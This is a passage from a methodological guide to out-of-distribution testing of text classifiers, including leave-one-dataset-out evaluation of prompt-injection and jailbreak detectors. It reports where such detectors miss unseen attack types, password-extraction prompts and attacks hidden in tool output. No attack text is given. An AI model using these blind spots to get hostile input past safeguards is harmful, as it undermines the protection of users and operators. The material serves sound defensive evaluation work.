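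How to group the data depends on what will be new when people use the classifier. The appliance dataset might contain forty reviews of the same kettle. If the classifier will be used on reviews of products that aren't on sale yet, all forty belong on the same side of the split. A random split is closer to actual use if the classifier will be used on more reviews of the same products, and grouping by product would then make the test too strict.

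Leakage in the ID test set also distorts the ID–OOD gap. Suppose the review classifier's 92% came from a random split, and it scores 89% when the developers put all reviews of a product on the same side of the split. Its score on film reviews is still 81%, so the gap shrinks from 11 points to 8 because the other 3 points came from leakage.

Near-copies can also lower a score. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets from minimal pairs, each made of two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair is the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and a false version with "Marine Corps". If a split puts one text in training and the other in the test set, the test text has a near-copy in training with the opposite label. A classifier that repeated the label of the most similar training text would mislabel the test text.

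Grouping doesn't remove regularities that run through a whole collection, so a grouped split can miss failures that appear on data from other sources. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept all prompts derived from the same seed on one side of the split. One detector reached an F1 score above 0.98 on the held-out prompts but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in a set from other public corpora. They had restricted this set to security-related prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower.

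### Holding out whole categories

Akhi also tested DeBERTa-v3 on three types of attack that appeared only in the test set, where they made up 488 of the 811 attacks. The training and test sets also shared no documents, attack texts or benign instructions. Accuracy fell from 100.0% to 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across three training runs. Flagging every prompt would have scored 66.0%, the share of test prompts that were malicious.

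The withheld attack types explain most of this drop. On average, the classifier missed 278 attacks and raised only 24 false alarms, and in a repeat of the experiment every attack it missed belonged to one of the three withheld types. It detected 88.1% of attacks of one withheld type but 18.2% of another, so the result depends heavily on which categories a researcher withholds.

ProtectAI v2, a published detector also fine-tuned from DeBERTa-v3, scored 93.6% on the same test prompts. Akhi attributes its higher score to broader coverage of attack types in its training data. If so, that data covered some of the supposedly unseen attack types, and the two scores don't show which detector generalises better.

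The effect of a new category also depends on the task. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of eight language models, using arguments about eight topics such as gun control and nuclear energy. They compared splits that mixed all the topics with splits that reserved some topics for testing. On the reserved topics, the average F1 score was 11.0 points lower for judging whether an argument was for, against or neutral, but only 0.5 points lower for part-of-speech tagging. A new topic brings new arguments and vocabulary but much the same grammar.

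### Leave-one-dataset-out

Prompts in the same dataset often share a format, a collection method and a style of writing, even when they belong to different categories. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation keeps these regularities from helping the classifier. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. For K datasets D₁ to D_K, the procedure is:

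1. Remove one dataset, D_i, completely.
2. Train a classifier, f₋ᵢ, on the other K − 1 datasets.
3. Calculate its score on D_i with a metric M, which gives LODO_i = M(f₋ᵢ, D_i).
4. Repeat for every dataset.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one dataset. Two of Fomin's 18 datasets contained attempts to extract a password from a model with identical instructions. Fomin merged them because otherwise each would have been in the training data when the other was the test set. This left 17 rounds of training and testing.

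The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's internal activity. Fomin measured them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. For the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 with five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 with LODO, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

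The LODO figure of 0.912 pools the predictions of 17 separately trained classifiers. If some of them generally give higher scores than others, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks the prompts in its own test set well. This may explain part of the drop, since the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

Accuracy on individual datasets avoids the pooling but still depends on the threshold. Six datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on other prompts from the same dataset with one that had seen none of it:

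| Dataset | Malicious prompts (%) | Accuracy with the dataset in training (%) | Accuracy under LODO (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two scores in each row are for the same dataset, so differences in difficulty between datasets largely cancel out, although the two samples of prompts weren't identical. The gaps range from 1.2 to 25.4 points, a spread that a single average wouldn't show. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, too few to distinguish its gap from zero.

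Other studies have found similar drops. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 datasets and found that AUC fell from 0.998 under cross-validation to between 0.81 and 0.92 under LODO, depending on the type of probe. The results varied greatly with the held-out dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that had over 98% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on but lost 15 to 99 points on others. A loss of 99 points means nearly every answer was wrong. This is far worse than guessing on a balanced test set, but it can easily happen when every test example has the same label.

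### Datasets with a single label

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. For example, all the Enron emails are benign, so a classifier can learn that anything resembling a business email is safe. Verma's classifiers could similarly rely on a newswire's house style.

Such a shortcut requires the classifier to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A rule that recognised every prompt's dataset and always answered with that dataset's more common label would be right on about 90% of the 105,000 prompts, without using any information about what makes a prompt malicious. The rule would have no basis for labelling prompts from a new dataset.

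The gap between cross-validation and LODO doesn't depend on testing with single-label datasets. When Fomin compared the two methods on five datasets containing both labels, the gap averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin left out a sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious, and including it would have raised the average to 41.1.

Single-label datasets may still be harmful as training data. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to check how much weight the classifier gave each of the model's internal features, leaving one dataset out of training in each round. Of the 50 most influential features, 14 lost at least half their weight in at least one round, and most of these depended on single-label datasets. Yet removing all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause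 the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets also failed to close it.

Minimal pairs avoid the problem because recognising an example's source gives no information about its label. In Wu and Wei's datasets, each pair contributes one example of each label, and when they embed a request in a longer text, they embed its harmless counterpart in the same text.

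AUC compares malicious prompts with benign ones, so it can't be calculated for a single-label dataset. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) could calculate it within only four of their 13 benchmarks. They therefore compared the malicious prompts in each dataset with the same fixed pool of benign prompts, which gave them an AUC for all nine datasets with malicious content. But with this method, differences in style between a dataset and the benign pool can affect the AUC as well as differences in intent.

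### The case against the strictest split

A strict split can remove knowledge that the deployed classifier would have. Akhi added 24 examples of two withheld attack types to the training data, and accuracy on a test set with the remaining examples of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Developers who learn of a new attack type can usually collect 24 examples, so the 75.5% score describes the classifier before they have had a chance to add them to the training data.

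But the improvement came partly from a shortcut. The training data contained no harmless prompts in the unusual forms of the added attacks, so the classifier learned to treat the form itself as a sign of malice. When Akhi tested it on new harmless prompts in the form of one attack type, the share it classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The 96.5% figure didn't reflect this because the test set had no such prompts either.

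LODO rounds also differ greatly in how much data they hold out. Fomin's datasets range from 400 prompts (HarmBench) to 15,000 (BIPIA). Leaving out BIPIA removes about 29% of the malicious prompts from training, whereas leaving out HarmBench removes less than 1%. A low score on BIPIA could therefore partly reflect a shortage of malicious training examples. Researchers must also decide whether to weight the average score by dataset size. The choice made little difference in Fomin's case, where accuracy was 81.8% when every prompt counted equally and 80.6% when every dataset did. The number of training runs also grows with the number of datasets, which is no problem for linear probes but can make fine-tuning a large model impractical.

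Even LODO doesn't remove all leakage. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in other datasets, all of them benign. Holding out one dataset leaves these copies in the training data, so removing them would probably widen the gap. Datasets can also resemble each other without sharing any prompts. Fomin's two datasets of direct harmful requests are very similar, and under LODO one stayed in training when the other was the test set. Holding out the whole category instead lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. But accuracy on one set of malicious emails rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the related datasets from training.

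LODO and random splits measure performance under different conditions, so a LODO score is not a corrected random-split score. A grouped split gives the better forecast when a company's future prompts will come from the same sources as its training data. LODO is more relevant when they will come from new sources, but its average is a good forecast only if those sources differ from the training data about as much as the datasets differ from one another. Fomin warns that LODO can overestimate or underestimate performance when the datasets don't represent real traffic. LODO results for one model also may not show which sources will be difficult for another. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of the attacks under LODO, and the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

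## Choosing test sets from other distributions

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation covers only the kinds of text already in the researchers' collection. To find out how the review classifier handles tweets, or sentences written to mislead it, they need test examples from elsewhere. The table lists six common kinds of OOD test set.

| Kind of test set | Example | What a low score may reveal | What else can lower the score |
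|---|---|---|---|
| Another natural domain | Train an inference model on telephone conversations and test it on letters | Reliance on the style or vocabulary of the training domain | Harder texts, different labelling rules |
| A later period | Ask about events from after the training data ends | Outdated knowledge or language | Harder questions |
| A challenge set | Test an inference model on pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning | One particular shortcut | Unusual sentences |
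| Adversarially collected items | Ask people to write sentences that fool a sentiment classifier | Weaknesses that nobody had thought of | Selection against one model, disputed labels |
| Altered rules | Set arithmetic problems in which "+" means multiplication | Reliance on the familiar rule | A new rule that is harder to carry out |
| Greater length or difficulty | Train on problems with up to five steps and test on longer ones | A method that works only on short problems | More chances to make a mistake |

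### Other natural domains

A change of domain doesn't always lower the score. The inference dataset MNLI includes sentence pairs from telephone conversations, face-to-face conversations and letters. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, Google's 2018 pretrained model, on only the telephone pairs (*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, 2020). It scored 81.4% on other telephone pairs, 80.8% on face-to-face conversations and 82.3% on letters. The ID–OOD gap for letters was −0.9 points, even though letters are written and telephone calls are spoken.

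Hendrycks and colleagues ran an early large study of out-of-distribution performance, with seven datasets and thirteen models. The tasks were sentiment analysis, inference, reading comprehension and judging how similar two sentences are. To create distribution shifts, they split some datasets by metadata, such as restaurant reviews by type of cuisine, and paired others, such as short film reviews by critics with long ones by ordinary viewers. The models ranged from simple ones based on word counts to pretrained Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all later language models.

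The pretrained Transformers often had smaller gaps than the older models. On the sentence similarity task, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text word by word) scored more than 35% lower on OOD texts, while RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pretraining data) scored slightly higher. Larger versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT did not have smaller gaps, although larger models in computer vision did. The largest of these language models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's larger models.

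RoBERTa was also more robust than the large version of BERT, which suggests that more varied pretraining data helps. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Some of the older models used word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on only about 3 billion.

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. They tested about 20 pretrained models on 13 OOD datasets, and the average score was 20% lower in relative terms than on the ID sets. The score of the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a drop of 14.6 points, or 16% of its ID score.

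Yang and colleagues also gave human annotators instructions and a few ID examples, then asked them to label 1,000 items from each OOD dataset. The annotators scored 81.3, which was 6.7 points above the best model. They also scored below 89.2, so some of the model's drop probably came from items that were harder or had debatable labels.

### Later periods

Language changes over time, and a model's training data always end before people start using it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect by pretraining a separate small model on each year of web text in three large corpora. If L(s, t) is the loss (prediction error) on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the excess loss is

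ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year corrects for some years' text being harder to predict. The difference, or excess loss, grew steadily with the number of years between training and testing. It was also larger when the model predicted text from after its training year than text from before it.

Scores on specific tasks don't always fall in the same way. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles and on predicting which papers a scientific article cites. Both versions did worse on more recent scientific articles but better on more recent news. The news articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before GPT-5.6 existed, so its training data could have covered the events in both the early and late questions. The later questions may have been easier, or the web may have contained more about the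 events in them.

How much a model's accuracy drops on material from after its training cutoff depends heavily on whether the task requires new facts. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, when most of the models' training data ended. Most models also refused to answer more often about these later events. A model can't deduce an election result from general ability, so this drop mainly reflects missing information. *Test of Time* (2025) compared accuracy on mathematics and physics questions from before and after several models' cutoff dates and found no consistent drop.

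### Challenge sets and adversarial collection

A challenge set is a test set that researchers build or select to expose a particular weakness. HANS, the set of inference pairs with full word overlap, is an example. Because its makers had one shortcut in mind, a low score is relatively easy to interpret. A high score is less informative, since the model may use another shortcut that the set doesn't test.

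With adversarial collection, researchers don't need to know a model's weaknesses in advance. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) built the sentiment dataset *DynaSent* in two rounds. In the first, they collected sentences from Yelp reviews, deliberately including many where a classifier's answer clashed with the review's star rating. In the second, they asked people to edit review sentences so that an improved classifier would get them wrong but other people would not. Five people then labelled each sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

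Potts and colleagues selected the second-round test sentences so that the improved classifier scored 33.3, which is chance level for three labels. That score therefore results from how they built the test. Their first classifier, which nobody was trying to fool in that round, scored 56.8 on the same sentences. A low score on an adversarial test set can depend heavily on which model its makers targeted.

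Phang, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this problem more widely. They used an algorithm that removes test items that are easy for an "adversary" model, and ran it with 18 different adversaries. Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets for all models, but the ranking of the models could change with the choice of adversary. The algorithm also disproportionately kept items whose labels annotators disagreed about. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to fool a model, the adversary model was again the most disadvantaged. Researchers therefore shouldn't use such a set to compare the adversary with other models.

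### Altered rules

Changing the rules of a familiar task can also make it new. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes simple calculations from GSM8K and alters the arithmetic in nine ways, such as using "+" for multiplication or reversing the digits of every number. The prompt contains solved examples, a description of the new rule, or both.

Altering a rule creates a concept shift, in which the same question has a different correct answer, so the test must include examples or a description of the new rule. Without either, most models scored slightly under 20%. This is about the share of questions for which the ordinary answer is also correct under the new rule, just as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4. The score doesn't measure the models' ability to follow new rules, because nothing in the input indicated what the rule was.

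Even with examples, a low score could mean either that the model can't learn a new rule or that it can't set aside the old one. O'Brien and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the operators with letters, so "5 + 4" became "5 A 4". Given eight examples, the open model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 96.4% with letters but only 28.8% when familiar operators had swapped meanings. It could easily learn the meaning of a new symbol, so its main difficulty was ignoring the usual meanings of familiar ones.

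Some new rules are also harder to carry out. With 512 examples and a description of the rule, the same model scored 99.6% when it had to replace the first number with the value of a trigonometric function, but 43.6% when it had to convert the result to another number base. *Absurd World* (2026) addresses this by changing the rules while keeping the task's complexity constant.

### How BOSS selects its datasets

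Researchers who want to use existing datasets often have many to choose from. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier studies chose mainly by popularity. They propose a more systematic procedure and used it to build BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks. Each task has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. For sentiment analysis, they began with seven candidates and took three steps:

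1. **Choose a large and varied ID set.** They ruled out two datasets without a "neutral" label and two with too few examples. From the remaining three, they chose Amazon, whose reviews cover 29 product categories and are more varied than Yelp's.
2. **Look for dissimilar OOD sets from different sources.** They used a model called SimCSE to turn every text into a vector, averaged the vectors within each dataset, and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages, multiplied by 100.
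3. **Favour the sets with the largest drop.** They fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model from Google, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on all the candidates.

| Dataset | Texts | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of T5-large (%) | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.94 | ID |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63 | None |
| DynaSent | Adversarially selected sentences | 57.30 | 47.38 | OOD |
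| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 49.22 | 89.25 | None |
| IMDb | Long film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69 | None |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16 | OOD |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.74 | 49.90 | OOD |

These figures suggest that some popular dataset pairs are weak tests of out-of-distribution generalisation. Several earlier studies, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, trained models on SST and tested them on IMDb, or the reverse. Both datasets contain film reviews, and their similarity is 84.62, one of the highest values for any pair. IMDb isn't much of a challenge for a model trained on Amazon reviews either, since T5-large scored higher on IMDb than on Amazon itself. A researcher who used only such pairs might conclude that a model was robust when it would fail on tweets.

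However, the similarity score misses important differences between datasets, such as length. IMDb reviews average about 230 words and SST texts average 19. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than either Yelp or IMDb is, but it produced the largest drop. Its similarity to Yelp, the source of its sentences, is 88.99, but T5-large scored 42 points lower on DynaSent than on Yelp. Subject matter can hardly explain this gap. DynaSent consists of single sentences instead of whole reviews, its makers chose many of them to be difficult, and its labels follow different rules.

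The third step builds a large gap into the benchmark. Average accuracy on the three chosen OOD sets is 57.5%, which is 33.5 points below ID accuracy. Averaged over all six candidates other than Amazon, the gap would be 15.9 points, or 25.5 without the two datasets that lack neutral reviews. Yuan and colleagues made similar choices for other tasks. For question answering, they rejected a dataset with passages from newspapers, Reddit and Amazon because the model did well on it, with an F1 score of 89.0 compared with 93.1 on the ID set.

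Their reason was that an easy benchmark soon stops being useful. This makes sense for comparing training methods, because there must be room for improvement. But the average gap on BOSS is not an estimate of how much accuracy a model typically loses in a new domain. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose the test sets before seeing any scores, ideally by sampling from the domains where people will use the model.

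### Checking that the labels match

Accuracy can also drop because the test set has labels that the classifier can't give. Suppose researchers test the review classifier, which can only answer "positive" or "negative", on a set of film reviews in which a third are labelled "neutral". If it still classified 92% of the other reviews correctly, it would score 61% overall. The gap would be 31 points, although the classifier was just as good at distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones. This is why Yuan and colleagues ruled out datasets with only two labels for training.

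The opposite mismatch can hide a drop. The IMDb reviews are all positive or negative, while the Amazon reviews also include neutral ones, which tend to be the hardest to classify. The first DynaSent classifier had F1 scores of 89 for positive Amazon reviews and 87 for negative ones, but only 54 for neutral ones. T5-large's scores of 92.69% on IMDb and 90.94% on Amazon are therefore not comparable. Without the neutral reviews, its Amazon score would probably be higher, and the apparent advantage on IMDb might disappear.

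Labels with the same name can also have different meanings. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means that the reviewer gave three stars. Yuan and colleagues used only reviews with one, three or five stars, so most texts with mild or mixed opinions presumably came from the three-star group. In DynaSent, "neutral" means that a sentence expresses no opinion, and a typical example is "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later". A classifier that had learned Amazon's rule perfectly could still get many DynaSent labels wrong.

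Potts and colleagues measured how much labelling rules matter by having people relabel part of SST, where "neutral" is the middle of a rating scale. The new labels matched the originals for 83% of positive sentences and 84% of negative ones, but for only 44 of the 229 neutral ones. Of the remaining neutral sentences, 64 were relabelled positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and 25 had no majority label.

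Neutral sentences make up a third of the DynaSent test set, so if the mismatch affected only them, it could account for at most 33.3 points of T5-large's 43.6-point gap. But it may also affect other sentences. DynaSent labels "Probably a little pricey for lunch" as negative, but someone who wrote that in a review might well give three stars. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Yuan and colleagues prompted without any Amazon examples, scored 85.6% on Amazon and 74.5% on DynaSent, a gap of only 11 points. We would expect a smaller gap like this if fine-tuning had taught T5-large a meaning of "neutral" that doesn't apply to DynaSent. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a much more capable model, which could also explain the smaller gap.

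Yang and colleagues required every OOD dataset in GLUE-X to have the same label types as the training set. This prevents mismatched label types, but the same label can still mean different things in different datasets. Researchers can check for this by relabelling a few hundred OOD examples according to the ID guidelines. If many labels change, part of the gap is due to the labelling rules. Separate scores for each label are also useful, because an average can hide a failure on one label.

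### Keeping the test set out of tuning

Researchers usually choose training settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop, by comparing options on a validation set, and save the test set for the end. If they repeatedly check their OOD score and keep the settings that raise it, they are using the OOD test set as a second validation set.

Choosing settings by their scores on the test set affects the final score in two ways. Some settings will do well by luck on the particular examples, a problem that a larger test set reduces. Others will do well because they suit the new domain. If developers try twenty versions of the review classifier and choose the best one for film reviews, it may also do well on new film reviews. But its score no longer shows how well it would cope with a domain its developers hadn't prepared for, such as tweets.

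Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe a severe case, VQA-CP, which is a benchmark of questions about images. Its makers split the questions so that the answers common in training for each type of question are rare in the test set, and vice versa. For example, if most training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most test questions with that beginning have the answer "no". They wanted to penalise models that guess from the wording without using the image.

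The benchmark has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. This favoured methods that gave answers that were rare in training, even if the researchers didn't intend it. To show how much a method could gain this way, Teney and colleagues used a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, with probability inversely proportional to their frequency in training. Such simple methods beat the best published results on some types of question.

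Teney and colleagues consider tuning on the test set more harmful with OOD data than with ID data. The best settings for an ID test set are usually close to the best ones for the training distribution, but the best settings for an OOD test set can be very different, so there is more to gain from adapting to it. Many of the VQA-CP researchers also retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before measuring ID accuracy, so their ID and OOD scores came from two different models. This concealed how badly the tuned models did on ID questions.

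One solution is to tune on ID data only, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. The chosen settings may not be the best for OOD data, but the OOD score then fairly measures how the model performs on data it wasn't tuned for. Alternatively, researchers can tune on one OOD set and test on another. For example, the review classifier's developers could tune it on book reviews and save film reviews and tweets for the final test.

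### Whether harder questions are a different distribution

Mordig and colleagues defined OOD problems as ones harder than the training problems in all their experiments. Their word problems had one to five steps in training and six to eighteen in the test. They also used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, with three to six characters in training and seven to ten in the OOD test.

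Testing a model on problems with more steps than those in its training data is a covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changes while the rules that determine the correct answer stay the same. But longer problems might be harder for any model, whatever its training data, in which case a lower score wouldn't be evidence of poor generalisation.

The accuracy of the smallest Llama model before and after reinforcement learning on the short problems supports this objection (averages in per cent, gaps in points):

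| | 1 to 5 steps | 6 to 10 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64 | 17 | 47 |
| After training | 96 | 70 | 26 |

The gap between the two sets was larger before training, when neither was ID for the model. Training on short problems then raised accuracy on the longer ones by 53 points, so the model had learned a great deal that carried over. A researcher who saw only the final 26-point gap might wrongly conclude that it had failed to generalise.

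Longer problems also offer more opportunities for error. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, its accuracy on a problem with n steps is pⁿ. The trained Llama model solved 90% of the five-step problems, so the formula predicts 0.90² = 81% for ten steps, but it solved only 60%. If errors are independent, the model must have made more errors per step in longer problems, either because it had trained only on short ones or because long problems are harder to keep track of.

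Better evidence that difficulty matters as a shift comes from training on hard questions and testing on easy ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the answers of more than 4,000 models to each. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

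P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

They then sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven language models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, whether the test questions were easier or harder than the training questions, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than before training. Training on hard questions helped less with easy ones, which harder test questions can't explain, so the match between training and test difficulty evidently matters as well, although the groups may also differ in topic or format.

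What people consider difficult isn't always difficult for models. Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of reasoning steps and estimated difficulty in GSM8K, but −0.08 in MATH, a collection of competition problems. A test set of problems with more steps may therefore not be harder, and "problems with six to eighteen steps" describes such a set more accurately than "harder" or "OOD". To estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from difficulty, researchers can train a second model on the longer problems and see how well it does on them.

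## Calculating the gap and separating shift from difficulty

The review classifier from the opening example scores 92% on appliance reviews and 81% on film reviews, a gap of 11 points. Some of what it learned from appliance reviews may not work for films. Film reviews may also be harder for any classifier, since critics use irony and an excellent film can have a grim plot. To separate these two explanations, the developers can train a second classifier of the same type on film reviews and test it on other film reviews. If it scores 84%, the classifier trained on appliance reviews does only 3 points worse on films. The other 8 points of the gap are the difference between the two classifiers' scores in their own domains.

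### Source drop, target drop and in-domain difference

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, turned this comparison into a set of definitions. They call the training domain the source and the new domain the target, and they use three scores:

- SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source.
- ST is the score of the same model on the target.
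- TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target.

The differences between these scores are

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

in-domain difference = SS − TT

The source drop is the ordinary ID–OOD gap. Adding and subtracting TT splits it into two parts:

SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

For the review classifier, this gives 11 = 3 + 8.

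Calderon and colleagues illustrate the point with a model that scores 90 on its training domain, A, and 75 on both B and C. It seems equally fragile in the two new domains. But a model trained on B scores 80 on B, while a model trained on C scores only 70 on C. Both source drops are 15, yet the target drop is 5 for B and −5 for C, where the model from A beats the one trained on C itself. The signs of the two drops define four scenarios, and the table adds two shifts that start from C:

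| Training → test | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Classic |
| A → C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | 20 | Observed |
| C → A | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 | −20 | Unobserved |
| C → B | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 | −10 | No challenge |

Ordinary testing would miss the unobserved scenario. The model trained on C scores 15 points higher on A than on C, so its developers would have no reason to suspect a problem, even though a model trained on A would score another 5 points higher on A. In the observed scenario, they would see a 15-point drop that training on the target wouldn't remove.

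Training on the target ought to help, so a small negative target drop may just be noise. Calderon and colleagues also describe a case in which a negative drop would be real. A model trained only on graduate mathematics might fail to learn even the basics because the problems are too hard, whereas a model trained on school mathematics could at least solve the warm-up problems in the graduate test.

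The in-domain difference is therefore an imperfect measure of how hard the test questions are. It compares two models as well as two test sets, so it also depends on how much a model can learn from each domain's training data. In the example, the model trained on A scores 75 on C, while the model trained on C scores 70, so C's training data must partly explain the lower score.

### Conditions for a fair target drop

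*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, had already argued for comparing models on the same test data. In one of its tasks, models find wheat heads in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where farmers plant more densely, so a drop between regions could partly reflect planting density. If a model trained on European images and one whose training data included North American images are both tested on the same North American images, a gap between their scores can't come from one test set being harder.

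A fair comparison needs a target training set as large as the source training set, but there is usually too little data for one. None of the ten WILDS datasets had enough labelled target examples. Where possible, the benchmark's developers instead replaced part of the source training data with target examples and kept the total about the same. On the wheat images, a model with this mixed training scored 63.3, compared with 49.6 for the model trained only on source images. The 13.7-point difference can't come from harder test images. It may understate the effect of the shift, because the mixed model had to learn both regions at once.

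Differences in difficulty distort the ordinary gap less when there are many domains and they are assigned to the test set at random. For a code-completion task, WILDS randomly divided thousands of software repositories between training and testing, so neither side was likely to be much harder. Accuracy on the names of methods and classes fell from 75.4% to 67.9% in new repositories.

Even with equal training sets, the target drop can include more than a failure to generalise. A model trained on the target learns its labelling rules, so if a label means different things in the two domains, as "neutral" does in Amazon and DynaSent, TT will be high and ST low even if the source model captures the meaning of the texts. A model trained on the target can also learn shortcuts that work only there, which raises TT.

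Random labelling errors cause less distortion. If a share ρ of the labels in a two-label test set is wrong, the measured target drop is (1 − 2ρ) times the true one. With 5% wrong labels, a 10-point drop would appear as 9 points. The same errors could distort the source drop much more if only one of the two test sets contained them.

### Results for seven tasks

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark that avoids several of these problems. It has seven tasks, each with five or six domains. Within a task, every domain has the same number of training examples. For sentiment analysis, the domains are reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines. For classification, they also balanced the labels, so that a change in label proportions couldn't cause a drop in performance. They tested 12 fine-tuned models and nine prompted ones on more than 14,000 shifts.

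The table shows results for two of the larger fine-tuned models, RoBERTa-large on the first four tasks and T5-large on the three that involve writing text. The last column gives the share of the variation in source drops that the in-domain difference explains (R²), averaged over all the fine-tuned models tested on the task. Scores are rounded.

| Task | Average in-domain score | Average cross-domain score | Average drop | Largest source drop | Largest target drop | Variation explained (%) |
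|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.3 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 | 27 |
| Sentiment | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 | 34 |
| Natural language inference | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 83 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Title generation | 66.5 | 65.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 92 |
| Summarisation | 62.4 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 95 |
| Question generation | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 96 |

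The average drop has only one column because the average source drop and the average target drop are equal when every domain serves as both source and target. The in-domain difference is 10 from A to B and −10 from B to A, so the two cancel out.

In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model judges opinions about particular features, such as a laptop's battery or a restaurant's service. Different products have different features, which may be why the drop is so large. The question-answering domains are all Wikipedia articles, sorted by subject, and moving between them hardly changes performance on average. The last three tasks are scored by similarity to a reference text, and even a poor answer can score well above zero. A one-point drop there isn't equivalent to a one-point drop in the classification tasks.

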